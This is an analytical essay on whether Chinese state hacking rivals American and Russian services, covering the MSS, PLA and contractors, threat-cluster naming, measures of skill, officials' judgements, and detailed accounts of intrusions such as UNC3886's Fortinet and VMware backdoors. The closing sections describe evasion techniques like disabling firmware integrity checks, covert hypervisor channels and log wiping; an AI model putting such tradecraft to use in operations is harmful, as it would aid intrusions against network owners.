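# Whether Chinese state hacking now matches the best Western and Russian services

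## The services being compared and what counts as skill

State hacking is when a government's operators, or people it pays, secretly break into other people's computer networks. Most of it is espionage, in which the intruders copy messages, designs or files and try to leave no trace. Some of it prepares for sabotage in a later conflict. Chinese operators have hacked on a large scale since at least 2003, and for about a decade Western observers usually described them as numerous and careless. Officials and investigators now rate their skill much higher, and some consider the best Chinese teams equal to the American ones.

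Whether Chinese state hacking matches the best Western and Russian services depends on which Chinese hackers one means and what one counts as skill. China has two large hacking services, a police ministry with its own interests, and many companies that work for all three. The answer matters to spies and diplomats, and lately also to companies that train AI models. These companies sort their possible attackers into levels and have to decide whether China belongs in the highest.

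### The Chinese side

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, dates from 1983, when the state merged an old Communist Party investigation department with the intelligence branches of the police ministry. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, began hacking before the MSS did, through the general staff department that intercepted foreign communications. *APT1*, a 2013 report by the American security firm Mandiant, identified one prolific group as the PLA's Unit 61398 in Shanghai and counted 141 companies that the group had broken into since 2006. The group was noisy and easy to trace. Mandiant watched its operators log in to their attack servers 1,905 times, and over 97% of those logins came from Shanghai internet addresses, on machines with simplified Chinese settings.

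The balance then shifted to the MSS. Kozy (2022), who had worked for the FBI and the security firm CrowdStrike, gives several reasons in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. American firms kept exposing PLA units. At the end of 2015 the PLA announced a reorganisation, during which it probably handed its cyber-espionage portfolio to the MSS. The MSS was also a more comfortable employer. Kozy mentions a recruit who had already been approached by the PLA but joined the MSS instead, for better pay and to avoid physical training and military dormitories.

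The MSS also had a technical bureau, the 13th, which set up a centre in 1998 to review software security. Nearly every Chinese security company that wants government contracts has to deal with this centre, so the ministry learns early which researchers are finding valuable flaws. Kozy considers this the ministry's real secret weapon.

Much of the known MSS hacking traces back to provincial bureaus, whose arrangements vary widely. *China’s Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Vanderlee, 2022), Mandiant's testimony at the same hearing, describes two of these arrangements from American indictments. In Hainan, prosecutors allege, the provincial bureau set up and directed a front company whose staff did the hacking. In Guangdong, two men allegedly hacked for their own profit and also with help from provincial bureau officers. Kozy adds a case in which MSS officers paid contractors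 to break into a European target. The contractors used tools from the Russian criminal underground, moved through the network and then handed their access to the officers.

He calls such contractors "relatively uneven in their capabilities" and says that the MSS ignores their private crimes as long as they deliver results. The dependence on companies seems to have grown since he testified. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) attributes Salt Typhoon, the 2024 campaign against American telephone companies, to a Chinese cybersecurity firm and says that the private sector makes China's hackers more effective.

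The Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, plays a smaller part abroad. It runs domestic surveillance and gives the MSS cover (the two often share premises). Files leaked from the contractor i-Soon in 2024 show that it also buys hacking services.

The PLA has reorganised its hackers twice. In December 2015 it put them into a new Strategic Support Force, together with its space and electronic-warfare units. Xi Jinping dissolved that force in April 2024. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) reports that its Network Systems Department became the Cyberspace Force, which now answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the PLA's high command. According to *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025), the Cyberspace Force handles offensive cyber operations and electronic warfare, while a separate Information Support Force defends the military's own networks.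 Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force*, which draws on thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar sources, places the Cyberspace Force's main operational infrastructure in five regional bases that match the PLA's military theatres.

There is little evidence that the 2024 change reflected a judgment about how good the PLA's hackers were. Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* explains the Strategic Support Force as a temporary home for units that were not yet ready to stand alone. Wuthnow disagrees, and thinks the force had become an extra layer of management that kept sensitive information from the leadership. On either account, the change was to the command structure above the operators, and the units and their missions probably carried over.

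The split between military and civilian services affects what Western investigators see. Vanderlee reports, from a Mandiant study of activity between 2017 and 2020, that groups with apparent PLA ties mostly operate within their theatre command's region, while MSS groups operate worldwide and are more likely to target the United States and Europe. If that still holds, the Chinese hacking that Western investigators see is mainly the work of the MSS and the companies around it.

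### The Western and Russian services

The main American hacking service is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and electronic signals. The CIA mostly runs human agents but also has its own hackers. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart and close partner.

The three Russian services that matter here are the SVR, which does foreign intelligence; the GRU, which is military intelligence; and the FSB, a domestic security service that also spies abroad. People who track them tend to associate the SVR with patience and the GRU with disruption.

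The comparison sets a few Western and Russian agencies against an entire Chinese market. "Chinese hackers" can mean an MSS officer, a soldier at a regional base, a salaried employee of a security firm, or a freelancer who also steals for himself. The average skill of that group will look worse than the NSA's average, even if the best hackers in each are equally good.

### How threat clusters get their names

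Investigators usually see the traces of a break-in rather than the service behind it. These traces include malware, server addresses and the hours when the intruder was typing. When several break-ins share enough of them, analysts group the break-ins into a threat cluster and give it a label. Mandiant compares this to linking burglaries by the thief's habits, and warns that some traces are stronger evidence than others. Finding a common tool proves little because anyone can download it. A custom backdoor that has been found nowhere else is much stronger evidence, though usually not enough by itself.

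Mandiant gives a new cluster a UNC ("uncategorized") number. It reserves APT ("advanced persistent threat") numbers for clusters that it believes a state sponsors and that mainly do espionage. CrowdStrike calls Chinese groups Pandas and Microsoft calls them Typhoons, so Mandiant's APT41 is CrowdStrike's Wicked Panda. These matches are approximate because each firm builds its clusters from the victims it happens to see.

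A label, then, is a name for a collection of evidence that may come from more than one office. Mandiant gives several reasons for this in an appendix. Groups share malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). People move between groups, or several groups hire the same freelancer. Sometimes two groups work together on one target. In Kozy's European case, an analyst who saw only the traces could easily have mistaken the contractors and officers for a single team, or for Russian criminals.

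In early 2021, at least five Chinese clusters used the same previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Vanderlee notes that the exploit code spread among Chinese groups before Microsoft had released a fix, and suggests that they may share a supplier or even a central coordinator. If so, the quality of the exploit reflects the skill of whoever wrote it rather than that of the groups caught using it.

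### What "sophisticated" means

Skilled intrusions are usually called "sophisticated", but the word is overused. Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019) lists victims who had blamed sophisticated hackers within roughly a year, including the Australian parliament, several banks, a hamburger chain and a high school with 1,200 students. Some of these hackers were skilled, but the word no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

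Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017) begins with two intrusions that were described in much the same terms. One was by the Equation Group, which is very probably part of the NSA. The Russian firm Kaspersky exposed the group in 2015. The other was the breach of the British telephone company TalkTalk that same year, after which police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The attackers used a well-known website attack that basic precautions would have stopped.

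Buchanan thinks attackers' skill is exaggerated because nearly everyone involved gains from it. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather blame a highly skilled attacker. An insurer is more likely to pay if the attack looks unavoidable, and security firms get attention for frightening reports. He thinks Mandiant's work on APT1 was solid, but that many of APT1's abilities weren't especially new. People also tend to infer skill from success, but crude methods work against weak defences, and an excellent team can fail.

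Buchanan's other argument, which he calls the conservation of sophistication, matters more for China. He says capable services have good reasons to use the least sophisticated method that will do the job. Public tools are cheap, need less training, and make it harder to tell who was responsible. A rare tool also loses much of its value once a defender finds it, because investigators can then search for it elsewhere. When Kaspersky found Equation's malware, it could spot the same code in important targets around the world. A simple intrusion therefore doesn't prove that the intruder could do nothing better.

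That argument is convincing, but it can be used to excuse every crude Chinese intrusion as deliberate restraint. One way to limit this is to look at mistakes instead of simplicity. A service may have good reasons to use a public tool, but not to let its programmers sign their malware, as one APT1 operator did with his nickname, UglyGorilla. Buchanan himself counts repeated or serious errors as signs of a weaker effort.

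### Six measures of skill

To replace the single word, Buchanan borrows a scheme from David Aitel, a former NSA operator, which grades how a team obtains its tools, uses them, communicates with them, tests them, keeps its foothold and protects its secrecy. Buchanan adds speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. Some of this is nearly invisible from outside (testing, for instance), and the scheme leaves out what a service does with the material it steals. For comparing countries on public evidence, a slightly different set works better:

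- Finding and using new flaws. A zero-day is a software flaw that intruders exploit before the maker has released a fix. A weak team waits for others to publish a flaw and then looks for victims who haven't updated. A strong one finds its own, and can chain several together.
- Quality of implants. An implant is software that an intruder leaves behind to keep access. The simplest kind installs itself like any other program and disappears when the owner reinstalls the operating system. The hardest kind to build sits underneath the operating system, in the code that runs the hardware, and survives.
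- Staying hidden inside the victim's network, for instance by clearing logs or by working with the administrative tools already there. A long stay is weaker evidence of this than it looks. APT1 kept its access for 356 days on average, noisy as it was, which says something about the defences of the time.
- Operational security, the care that operators take not to reveal themselves, their employer, their tools or their infrastructure. A team can escape its victim's notice for years and still be simple to identify once someone finds it. APT1's operators logged in to Facebook and Twitter from their attack servers, because Chinese censorship blocked those sites at home. At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Project Sauron used different infrastructure and techniques for each target, so that finding one operation would not expose the rest.
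- Choosing targets and using the data. In 2019 Mandiant found malware from APT41 on a telephone company's text-message servers. It saved a message only if it involved a listed phone or subscriber number and contained a listed keyword. That is a well-chosen place to listen, and a selective way to do it. What happens to the data afterwards is mostly out of view, so the evidence here will always be thinner.
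- Consistency between teams. Three of the Chinese clusters that exploited the Exchange flaws in 2021 appeared to pick their targets carefully. Others scanned the internet and broke into tens of thousands of servers.

Scale and harm are not on the list. Vanderlee says two things set Chinese espionage apart: what Beijing wants to know, and its scale, with more groups, break-ins and zero-days than any other country. But a country with many mediocre teams could produce larger totals than one with a single superb team. Harm is also a poor measure of skill, because the teenagers who hacked TalkTalk used an old technique, yet the company received the largest fine its regulator had ever imposed. Buchanan treats an ambitious mission as a sign of skill, and he is right when the mission is difficult in itself, as with Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges while hiding the damage from their operators,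 but not when it only repeats an easy operation many times.

### Peak capability and typical quality

The Equation Group had a module that rewrote the internal software of hard drives from twelve manufacturers and remained even after the drive was wiped. Researchers believe the group deployed it only five times. Those five uses show peak capability, meaning what a country's best team can do when the target is important enough, but they are little evidence of typical quality, meaning how well ordinary teams work day to day.

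Many arguments about China confuse its hackers' peak skill with their typical skill. An official who says that Chinese hackers rival the NSA may be thinking of one or two excellent teams, while a journalist who finds a contractor's leaked chat logs amateurish is looking at ordinary work, so both can be right. A provincial hospital will face hackers of typical skill, but an organisation that holds something Beijing badly wants has to plan for the best ones.

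A service's peak skill is also what outsiders are least likely to see, because they can study only operations that somebody discovered. Project Sauron ran for at least five years before anyone described it in public. Mandiant followed APT1 across seven years of break-ins and still thought it had seen only a small fraction of what the group had done, even though APT1 did not hide well. A service that never made mistakes would leave no public record, so the record overstates how careless every service is, especially those that run many operations.

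The evidence of a service's skill also depends on who investigates it. Western investigators have had many more chances to see a Chinese team make mistakes than an American one. Mandiant learned about APT1 by responding to breaches at its victims, 87% of which had their headquarters in countries where English is the native language. The public knows about Equation through a Russian company and the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

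## Judgements by officials, incident responders and published rankings

The opinions of people who investigate Chinese hackers carry some weight even without stated reasons, because these people see evidence they cannot publish. Intelligence officials see the most. In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard from Kozy and Vanderlee, called China a "formidable threat" and accused it of stealing intellectual property "at industrial scale". That judgement was mainly about danger and volume.

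A country can be a formidable threat without equalling the best. From 2023 on, several officials and investigators went further than calling China a threat and compared it with particular rivals. Their comparisons ranged in scope from one break-in to a whole country's offensive power.

### From "getting better" to "rival"

Kevin Mandia, then head of Mandiant, made an early comparison in a 2023 interview for Dark Reading's *China 'Innovated' Its Cyberattack Tradecraft, Mandia Says*. He described a break-in at a defence company by UNC3886, a Chinese threat cluster that had hidden inside the victim's firewalls. In his opinion, more work had gone into it than into the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in 2020. In that operation, hackers slipped a backdoor into the updates of a widely used network-management program, and thousands of organisations installed it. The American government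 identified the hackers as belonging to the SVR, a Russian intelligence service.

Mandia was well placed to judge, because his company had discovered the SolarWinds operation after falling victim to it. But he was comparing the work that went into two operations, which is an imperfect measure of skill because a harder target or a clumsier method also takes more work. He also chose the intrusion he considered the best of 2022, which he called the "apex attack", so his comparison concerns China's peak capability and is little evidence about ordinary Chinese teams.

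Mandia's other remark, "Everybody got better, but China got way better", compares Chinese hackers with their own past, specifically in covering their tracks. He said Chinese groups had traditionally not bothered to do this, whereas this team removed internet addresses from the victim's logs. The victim noticed the intrusion when more than a dozen firewalls crashed and failed to restart, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake. Mandia thought that without the crashes the victim might not have noticed for a very long time.

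Later in 2023 General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, took questions at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Asked whether China had eclipsed the United States in cyber-espionage, he answered "No. No. No," then added, "Are they getting better? Yes," as Matishak reported in *NSA chief*. In the preceding months, investigators had linked Chinese hackers to break-ins at the email accounts of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing, and Microsoft had warned of others inside critical infrastructure, including on Guam.

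Nakasone probably knew the American side better than anyone else who has made such comparisons in public. He denied that China had overtaken the United States, but that could have meant China had caught up or was still ten years behind. As director of the NSA, he would also have been unlikely to say publicly that a rival had surpassed his own agency.

Official American wording has changed less than one might expect. According to The Record's *China’s cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*, the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment credited China with "formidable cyber capabilities", which it had demonstrated by compromising American infrastructure, but did not declare parity. The congressional commission had also used the word "formidable" three years earlier. Documents that many agencies must agree on tend to be carefully worded, so the omission doesn't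 mean that American analysts reject the claim of parity.

Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, was less careful. "China has arrived as a cyber superpower," she said at a company event in April 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google Threat Intelligence explains China's evolving cyber tactics* (2025). "Superpower" implies a high rank, but she doesn't claim in the published accounts of her remarks that China equals any particular country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud* (2025) gives a longer account of her reasons, which concern Chinese groups' methods. The groups had used many more zero-days since 2021 and concentrated on firewalls and similar devices, which don't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. They also rented their attack infrastructure and replaced it roughly every 30 days, so that defenders could no longer recognise them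 by their servers.

These are stronger reasons than the word "superpower" suggests. Changing servers every month directly counters the kind of tracing that exposed APT1. Joyce also said the groups often break in with ordinary, widely available malware and install their full backdoors only once they have access. Buchanan would expect this of a capable service.

The New York Times' *‘Unrestrained’ Chinese cyberattackers may have stolen data from almost every American* (2025) reports that unnamed officials and experts saw Salt Typhoon, the campaign against telephone companies, as evidence that China's capabilities "rival those of the United States and its allies". The article appeared in September 2025, shortly after a group of allied governments issued a joint statement about the campaign.

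As the newspaper presents it, the case for this judgement rests mostly on the campaign's reach. The hackers had targeted more than 80 countries and may have taken information from nearly every American. Cynthia Kaiser, who had overseen FBI investigations into the campaign, could not imagine that any American had been spared "given the breadth". It was unclear whether the hackers had wanted ordinary people's data or had collected it incidentally. British authorities had found that the attackers exploited old vulnerabilities, which highly skilled hackers may do but which doesn't require great skill. The officials seem to have inferred the hackers' ability from the size of the operation.

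Jennifer Ewbank, formerly the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, made a more careful comparison in the same article. She recalled that a decade earlier Western allies had worried about Chinese thefts that used more rudimentary techniques, whereas they now faced patient campaigns with "a high level of technical sophistication". Like Mandia's remark about 2022, this compares China with its own past, so it doesn't show whether China has caught up with the best services.

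### The Dutch judgement of April 2026

The MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, made the plainest claim of equality. It wrote in its public annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), that China is now probably level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. The claim is a single sentence beginning with "al met al" ("all in all").

The MIVD gives its verdict on parity directly after a passage about the PLA. It writes that the PLA reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and brought technical capabilities together. As a result, the service says, PLA hackers could keep changing their tools and infrastructure during 2025 and react quickly to opportunities, and China can probably combine hacking with military operations better than before. The MIVD does not explain its method, describe what American hackers can do, or define "offensive cyber capabilities".

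That last omission matters because the phrase usually covers sabotage and support for troops as well as espionage. The MIVD may have been thinking more of usefulness in war than of skill at breaking in undetected, since the sentence just before its verdict concerns military operations. A country could be equal in that sense if it had many competent hackers under one command and had prepared access to the right power stations.

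The reorganisation also does little to explain a jump in skill. The Cyberspace Force was less than a year old when 2025 began, and a new command doesn't make anyone better at writing implants. It could, however, let every unit use tools and servers that each had previously kept to itself. That would produce the flexibility the Dutch observed without much change in the skill of the best people.

The MIVD found that in 2025 several parts of a single PLA unit were competing to find vulnerabilities in one type of edge device, meaning a router, firewall or VPN gateway between a network and the internet. The Record noted that Western services had not published this sort of detail about PLA hacking units before.

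Such competition could mean that the PLA has enough capable researchers to set them racing against each other, and that a way into that device is worth the expense. It could just as well mean poor coordination, since two teams that find the same flaw have duplicated work. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence about quality. But traces on a victim's machine would hardly reveal which office of a Chinese unit was looking for what, so the Dutch probably had some inside access, perhaps through an agent, an intercepted conversation or a hack of their own. If so, their judgement about parity may rest on much better evidence than the annual report contains.

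The MIVD also estimates that defenders probably detect and stop only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests. The low rate may reflect weak defences as well as Chinese stealth. The civilian service's annual report, AIVD (2026), quotes a national assessment that traces many incidents to organisations neglecting basic digital hygiene and advises the average organisation not to fixate on complex threats. Weak defences let mediocre intruders go unnoticed as well as good ones, as they once did with APT1. The low detection rate also gives the MIVD reason to be unsure of its own ranking, because a service that misses most of an opponent's operations is likely to know least about the best of them.

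As the military intelligence service of a close American ally, the MIVD presumably knows more about American hacking than any journalist does. But allies don't usually show each other their best tools, so the Dutch comparison rested on partial knowledge of American hacking as well as of Chinese hacking.

Press reports then made the claim stronger. In *China's cyberspying targets Western defense industry, Dutch intel chief says*, Mackrael and Michaels attribute to the MIVD's head, Vice Admiral Peter Reesink, the view that Chinese cyber-espionage is now as sophisticated as American. His service's report doesn't make this claim about skill at spying. Reesink may well believe it, but the words are the reporters' paraphrase. The MIVD had called the threat "extensive and professional", but The Record wrote that it was so sophisticated that defenders regularly miss it. The Stack's *China's cyber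 skills are on par with US, Dutch intelligence agency warns* attributed the parity judgement to both Dutch services. Even if both hold it, they investigate foreign hacking programmes together, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two.

The defence committee of the Dutch lower house sent the minister questions about the MIVD's annual report, and the answers of 29 June 2026 appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). Nobody asked about China's parity with the United States, and the minister didn't mention it. One party did ask for the assumptions behind another MIVD judgement, that Russia could be ready for a regional conflict with NATO within a year after the fighting in Ukraine ends. The minister refused to give them in public, saying this would harm national security, and would probably have refused a question about China too.

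### Sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy

Nikita Shah, a senior fellow at CSIS, where Nakasone had spoken, soon published a much fuller argument in *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. She claims that in some areas, such as offensive cyber, China "even outpaces" the United States. She cites the Dutch judgement in support, although the MIVD said only that China was probably equal. She groups her evidence under sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy.

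She judges the sophistication of Chinese hackers largely by the systems they have reached. These include energy, transport and water systems, the Treasury, the National Guard, the systems police use for wiretaps, and telephone networks. Two years on, the United States still cannot confidently say it has removed the hackers from those telephone networks. The list is alarming, but it is better evidence of access than of skill. The telephone networks are the strongest evidence of skill because their defenders knew about the intruders and were looking for them, though part of the explanation may be that such a huge network is hard to search.

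Shah's most specific technical point is that Salt Typhoon's operators seem to have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because they picked individuals, including Trump and Vance, out of an enormous volume of material. They may not have needed them, since APT41's text-message malware was already selective in 2019 using only a list and a simple program.

Shah also mentions "suggestions" that China may have built its own version of Claude Mythos Preview a few years ago. Mythos Preview is a model from the American AI company Anthropic, and it interests Shah because it can find flaws in software. If China had an equivalent years earlier, and a more autonomous one, it would be far ahead in one of the most valuable skills in hacking. But Shah doesn't name anyone who made these suggestions, and the claim is unverified, so it should carry no weight in the comparison until someone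 produces evidence for it.

Her case is strongest on scale. Hacking competitions, universities, practice ranges and militia units feed a pool of talent that she puts in the hundreds of thousands. Private companies hunt for zero-days, and Chinese law obliges them to pass what they find to the state. The congressional commission had complained in 2022 that the state gets these reports before the public does. None of this is skill in itself, but a country that trains and tests so many people will probably find a few exceptional hackers, and early knowledge of other people's discoveries gives them better material. Scale is therefore at least indirect evidence that China's best hackers are very good. It is weaker evidence about the average, because a larger pool also contains more mediocre hackers.

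Shah's examples of stealth are break-ins through edge devices, attacks on cloud services, covert networks that disguise where traffic comes from, and "living off the land", which means using the administrative tools already on a victim's system instead of bringing malware. She concedes that this might not seem very significant by itself, but thinks China stands out because thousands of actors do it. Her evidence of stealth is therefore further evidence of scale, though it does count against the old picture of Chinese hackers as uniformly noisy.

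Shah's remaining heading, strategy, covers China's aims. She says China has identified the systems Western societies depend on, telecommunications above all, and has directed its hackers at them. She adds that the latest five-year plan commits the country to becoming a cyber superpower, as well as a power in manufacturing, quality, aerospace and transport. Beijing uses "cyber superpower" to describe a national development goal, so the term is an awkward label for how well a hacking team works.

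Shah makes a good case that China rivals the United States as a power in cyberspace. She does less to show that Chinese operators are as skilled as American ones, because much of her evidence concerns reach, numbers and intentions. She says almost nothing about what the NSA can do, though showing that one country "outpaces" the other requires assessing both. She rightly warns against portraying China as "10,000 feet tall".

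### Rankings of countries

Two research institutes have tried to compare countries more systematically. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), based in London, assessed fifteen countries in seven categories, including strategy, command, the security of a country's own networks, diplomatic influence and offensive capability. The IISS put the United States alone in the highest of three tiers. It put China and Russia in the second, with countries such as Britain and Israel.

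News coverage reduced this to the claim that China was a decade behind. Schaake pointed out in *China's cyber security a decade behind the US, despite hype* that the IISS had found China behind in cyber security, meaning the protection of its own systems. This made the country relatively vulnerable but did not change its capacity or willingness to break into other people's networks.

The 2022 edition of the National Cyber Power Index, produced by Harvard's Belfer Center, scored thirty countries and ranked the United States first, China second and Russia third. Its scores combine each country's capabilities with its apparent intent to use them. They cover aims such as monitoring the country's own population, building a technology industry and shaping international rules, as well as foreign espionage and sabotage.

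Neither exercise measures tradecraft, the methods and discipline with which a service breaks in, hides and collects what it wants. A country can gain points by publishing a strategy or growing its software industry, even if its operators get no better, while a small, superb team would hardly change the total. To score many countries in the same way, researchers also need indicators that are public for all of them, which rules out the quality of secret implants. An institute can ask experts to fill the gap, but the score is then only as reliable as their view of secret work, and expressing that view as a number makes it look more certain than it is.

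Such an index also depends on how much weight each component gets. A reader who cares only about espionage would choose very different weights from one who cares about regulation, and might rank the countries differently using the same data. Both rankings also came out before Salt Typhoon became public and before the PLA created its Cyberspace Force, so they can't confirm or refute what officials said in 2025 and 2026.

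### What the witnesses know and what they gain

The statements since 2023 are not independent of one another, although they look like a growing consensus. Mandia and Joyce spoke for the same company, because Google had bought Mandiant. Allied governments investigated Salt Typhoon together, and the Dutch services signed the joint statement that prompted the talk of rivalry in September 2025. Shah then cited the Dutch. Half a dozen confident judgements may therefore rest on two or three bodies of evidence. These are large, and outsiders have nothing comparable, but a mistake in one would affect several of the judgements.

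Most of the witnesses also benefit when an opponent looks strong. In his foreword to the MIVD report, Reesink calls a revision of the Dutch intelligence law necessary. In answers recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the minister explains that the government has in mind a separate set of rules for persistent opponents such as China and Russia, under which the services would more easily meet the test of necessity and proportionality. The more capable China looks, the easier that law is to defend. The minister also wrote, about the MIVD's estimate of Russia, that the service publishes such information to raise public awareness. That aim is reasonable, but it favours memorable sentences over qualified ones. In Washington, Shah wants the government to reverse cuts that she says have "crippled" the main American cyber agencies.

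Security companies have products to sell. Joyce spoke at Google Cloud Next, where Google was keen to show off its leadership in security and presented a range of new products, according to TechRadar's *China “has completed its journey to cyber superpower”* (2025). But she also told reporters there that ordinary criminals are responsible for most attacks. Her colleague Heather Adkins added that these criminals tend to rely on stolen passwords and phishing (messages that trick people into letting an attacker in). Their remarks suggest that they weren't only trying to frighten customers with China, although Google also sells protection against criminals.

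Buchanan's point that hacked companies would rather blame a brilliant attacker also applies to governments. The companies that investigators linked to Salt Typhoon had been operating since at least 2019, according to The New York Times, yet nobody uncovered the campaign until 2024. An official who was supposed to notice is more comfortable blaming a superb opponent than an unpatched router. Nakasone's interests were mixed. As a commander asking for money, he might have wanted to present China as strong, but as head of the NSA he had to defend the agency's reputation, and he defended it that day.

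Most of these incentives are old, so they explain less than they seem to. Intelligence services already wanted larger budgets and security firms already wanted customers in 2013, when Mandiant described how careless APT1 was. If they now describe Chinese hackers as excellent, the most likely reason is that they have seen better work. The American budget cuts and the Dutch bill are recent, though, so the latest and strongest wording deserves some suspicion. These judgements are better evidence that China has improved a great deal than that it has reached any exact rank.

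Beijing's own statements are of little help in judging its hackers' skill, because it admits to no hacking. When the Dutch government announced in February 2024 that Chinese hackers had planted malware in a network used by its military, the Chinese embassy in The Hague replied that China "always firmly opposes and cracks down on cyber attacks". It also rejected "malicious speculations and groundless accusations", as Hong Kong Free Press' *As Netherlands accused Chinese hackers of spying, Beijing slams groundless claims* (2024) reports. The reply addressed only responsibility for that break-in. Because Beijing doesn't discuss how well its hackers work, nearly everyone who does so in public is on the side accusing it.

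### Few comparisons with Russia

Almost all of these people measured China against the United States. They mentioned Russia much less often, although its services have long been the other obvious standard. Mandia came closest to directly comparing Chinese and Russian skill in his remark about SolarWinds, but he compared only one operation from each country and made no general claim about Russian hackers.

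Reesink compared China with Russia in a Politico interview quoted in The Gaze's *Dutch Spy Chief*. He said China has "a very complex, organized cyber system" and called it more threatening than Russia. A threat depends on numbers and intentions as well as ability, so China could be the larger threat even with less skilled hackers. In the same answer, Reesink admitted that his service does not fully grasp what the Chinese can do, which makes it harder to know how much confidence to put in the claim that China matches any other country.

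The MIVD's annual report discusses China and Russia separately. It says that Russian operations range from fairly simple phishing to advanced malware, and that Russian actors are growing in number and capability. It adds that they attack at a high pace, partly because they automate some of the work, including with AI. The service does not rank Russia against China or the United States. The AIVD describes the threat from the Chinese and Russian programmes as undiminished, and likewise does not say there which is more capable.

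The clearest difference is in sabotage. Joyce told reporters in 2025 that Russia, Iran and North Korea have all launched destructive attacks and that China has not, even though it has gained access to energy and water systems in the United States and allied countries. She thought China probably has "a capability we haven't seen". If she is right, Chinese hackers may be able to do what the GRU has done, or more. But Russian teams have had to make their attacks work against real power companies whose staff were trying to restore the supply, and it is very hard to judge China's ability from access it has not yet used.

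## Intrusions that show high technical skill

Officials who call Chinese hackers equal to American ones rarely publish their evidence, but investigators publish detailed accounts of individual break-ins, which let outsiders judge the hackers' skill. Four of these accounts show unusually skilled intruders: a break-in through Fortinet firewalls, a campaign against American companies with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, the theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud, and a series of attacks on Cisco firewalls. Investigators link the groups behind the first three to China with varying confidence. The link is much weaker in the Cisco case.

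All but the Microsoft intrusion took place largely on edge devices and on hypervisors, which let one physical machine act as many virtual ones. Ordinary monitoring software usually can't run on either. Carmakal's *Prepared Statement* (2024), testimony to Congress by Mandiant's chief technology officer, describes how Chinese groups adapted. Before 2015 they mostly emailed malicious attachments to employees and put backdoors on Windows computers. Several groups would break into the same company for the same data, apparently unaware of each other. Now they look for flaws in devices that their victims can't inspect. A company that suspects its firewall has been compromised often has to ask the manufacturer for permission to look inside, and some manufacturers refuse.

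The manufacturers' secrecy hampers attackers too. Mandiant points out that even a device's owner normally can't reach its operating system, so writing malware for it takes time, money and considerable expertise. After that, the work gets easier because the malware can use functions that the manufacturer has already tested, and it needs little disguise because nobody is looking for it. A short, simple implant on a firewall may therefore have taken a lot of preparation.

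### The Fortinet firewalls

The break-in that impressed Kevin Mandia appears to be the one that Fortinet investigated after a customer's firewalls crashed. The customer ran them in a mode that meets a US government security standard. In that mode, a firewall checks its own firmware, the built-in software it starts from, and shuts down if anything has changed. UNC3886 had added a backdoor to the firmware and altered the start-up sequence so that the backdoor ran first.

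The firewalls had all failed at the same time and contained the same alterations. According to Qualys' *Fortinet FortiOS Path Traversal Vulnerability (CVE-2022-41328)* (2023), a summary by another security firm, this led the investigators to suspect FortiManager, the central system the customer used to manage its firewalls. The intruders had taken over FortiManager and were using it to send scripts to the firewalls. They also exploited a flaw, then unknown to Fortinet, that let them write files to restricted locations.

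Fortinet rated the flaw only medium in severity and did not at first mention that anyone had exploited it, as SecurityWeek noted. The rating makes some sense, because an intruder needed high-level access to use the flaw. UNC3886 already had that access, and the flaw helped it turn control of one management system into lasting control of many firewalls.

The intruders took care to hide. Their firewall backdoor contacted its operators only after receiving a specially marked ping, a routine network test message. On FortiManager, they disabled the start-up firmware check and then restored it each time, probably so that nobody would notice the change. They evidently knew about integrity checks, but they still set one off on the firewalls, which exposed them. Perhaps they had never tested their implant on a firewall in the government mode.

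The crash made Mandiant suspicious, and so did the Fortinet devices' connections to a backdoor in the victim's VMware hypervisors, according to Industrial Cyber's *UNC3886 Chinese hackers target telecoms, government, technology, DIB in espionage attacks*. Mandiant had disclosed the group's VMware malware in September 2022, and that earlier discovery probably helped it recognise this intrusion. The Record reports that the break-in was linked to China based on the choice of victims and the use of techniques and malware already known from Chinese groups.

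The VMware malware was at least as impressive as the firewall implant. UNC3886 installed it through the packages that add software to a hypervisor, a method Mandiant had never seen an attacker use. The group sent commands through an internal channel between the hypervisor and its virtual computers. Ordinary network monitoring does not detect this traffic because it never crosses the network. When one victim restricted access to its FortiManager system in the middle of an intrusion, the group improvised and regained control by bringing in a tool that redirected network traffic.

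*Cloaked and Covert* (Boonyakarn, Chew and colleagues, 2024) lists four zero-days in UNC3886's operations, one of which the group had exploited since late 2021. The group kept footholds in network devices, hypervisors and virtual computers at once, so that losing one would not end the operation. It was less original on the virtual computers themselves, where it relied heavily on two publicly available rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's files and activity. It had modified both, but two versions of one rootkit had the same administrator password, which mostly runs down the left-hand columns of a keyboard.

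The group also tried two backdoors that took their instructions through GitHub and Google Drive. APT41 and other Chinese groups have also used one of these backdoors or a close variant of it. Boonyakarn and colleagues found the two backdoors on only a few machines and think the group abandoned them because a server that keeps contacting Google Drive looks odd. UNC3886 deleted so many traces that the investigators couldn't tell at first what it wanted. They found surviving logs of its network scans in unused disk space.

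According to MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hackers' techniques, UNC3886 also combined custom and public code in its attacks on Juniper routers, which Mandiant described in March 2025. The group used custom malware based on a public backdoor called TINYSHELL.

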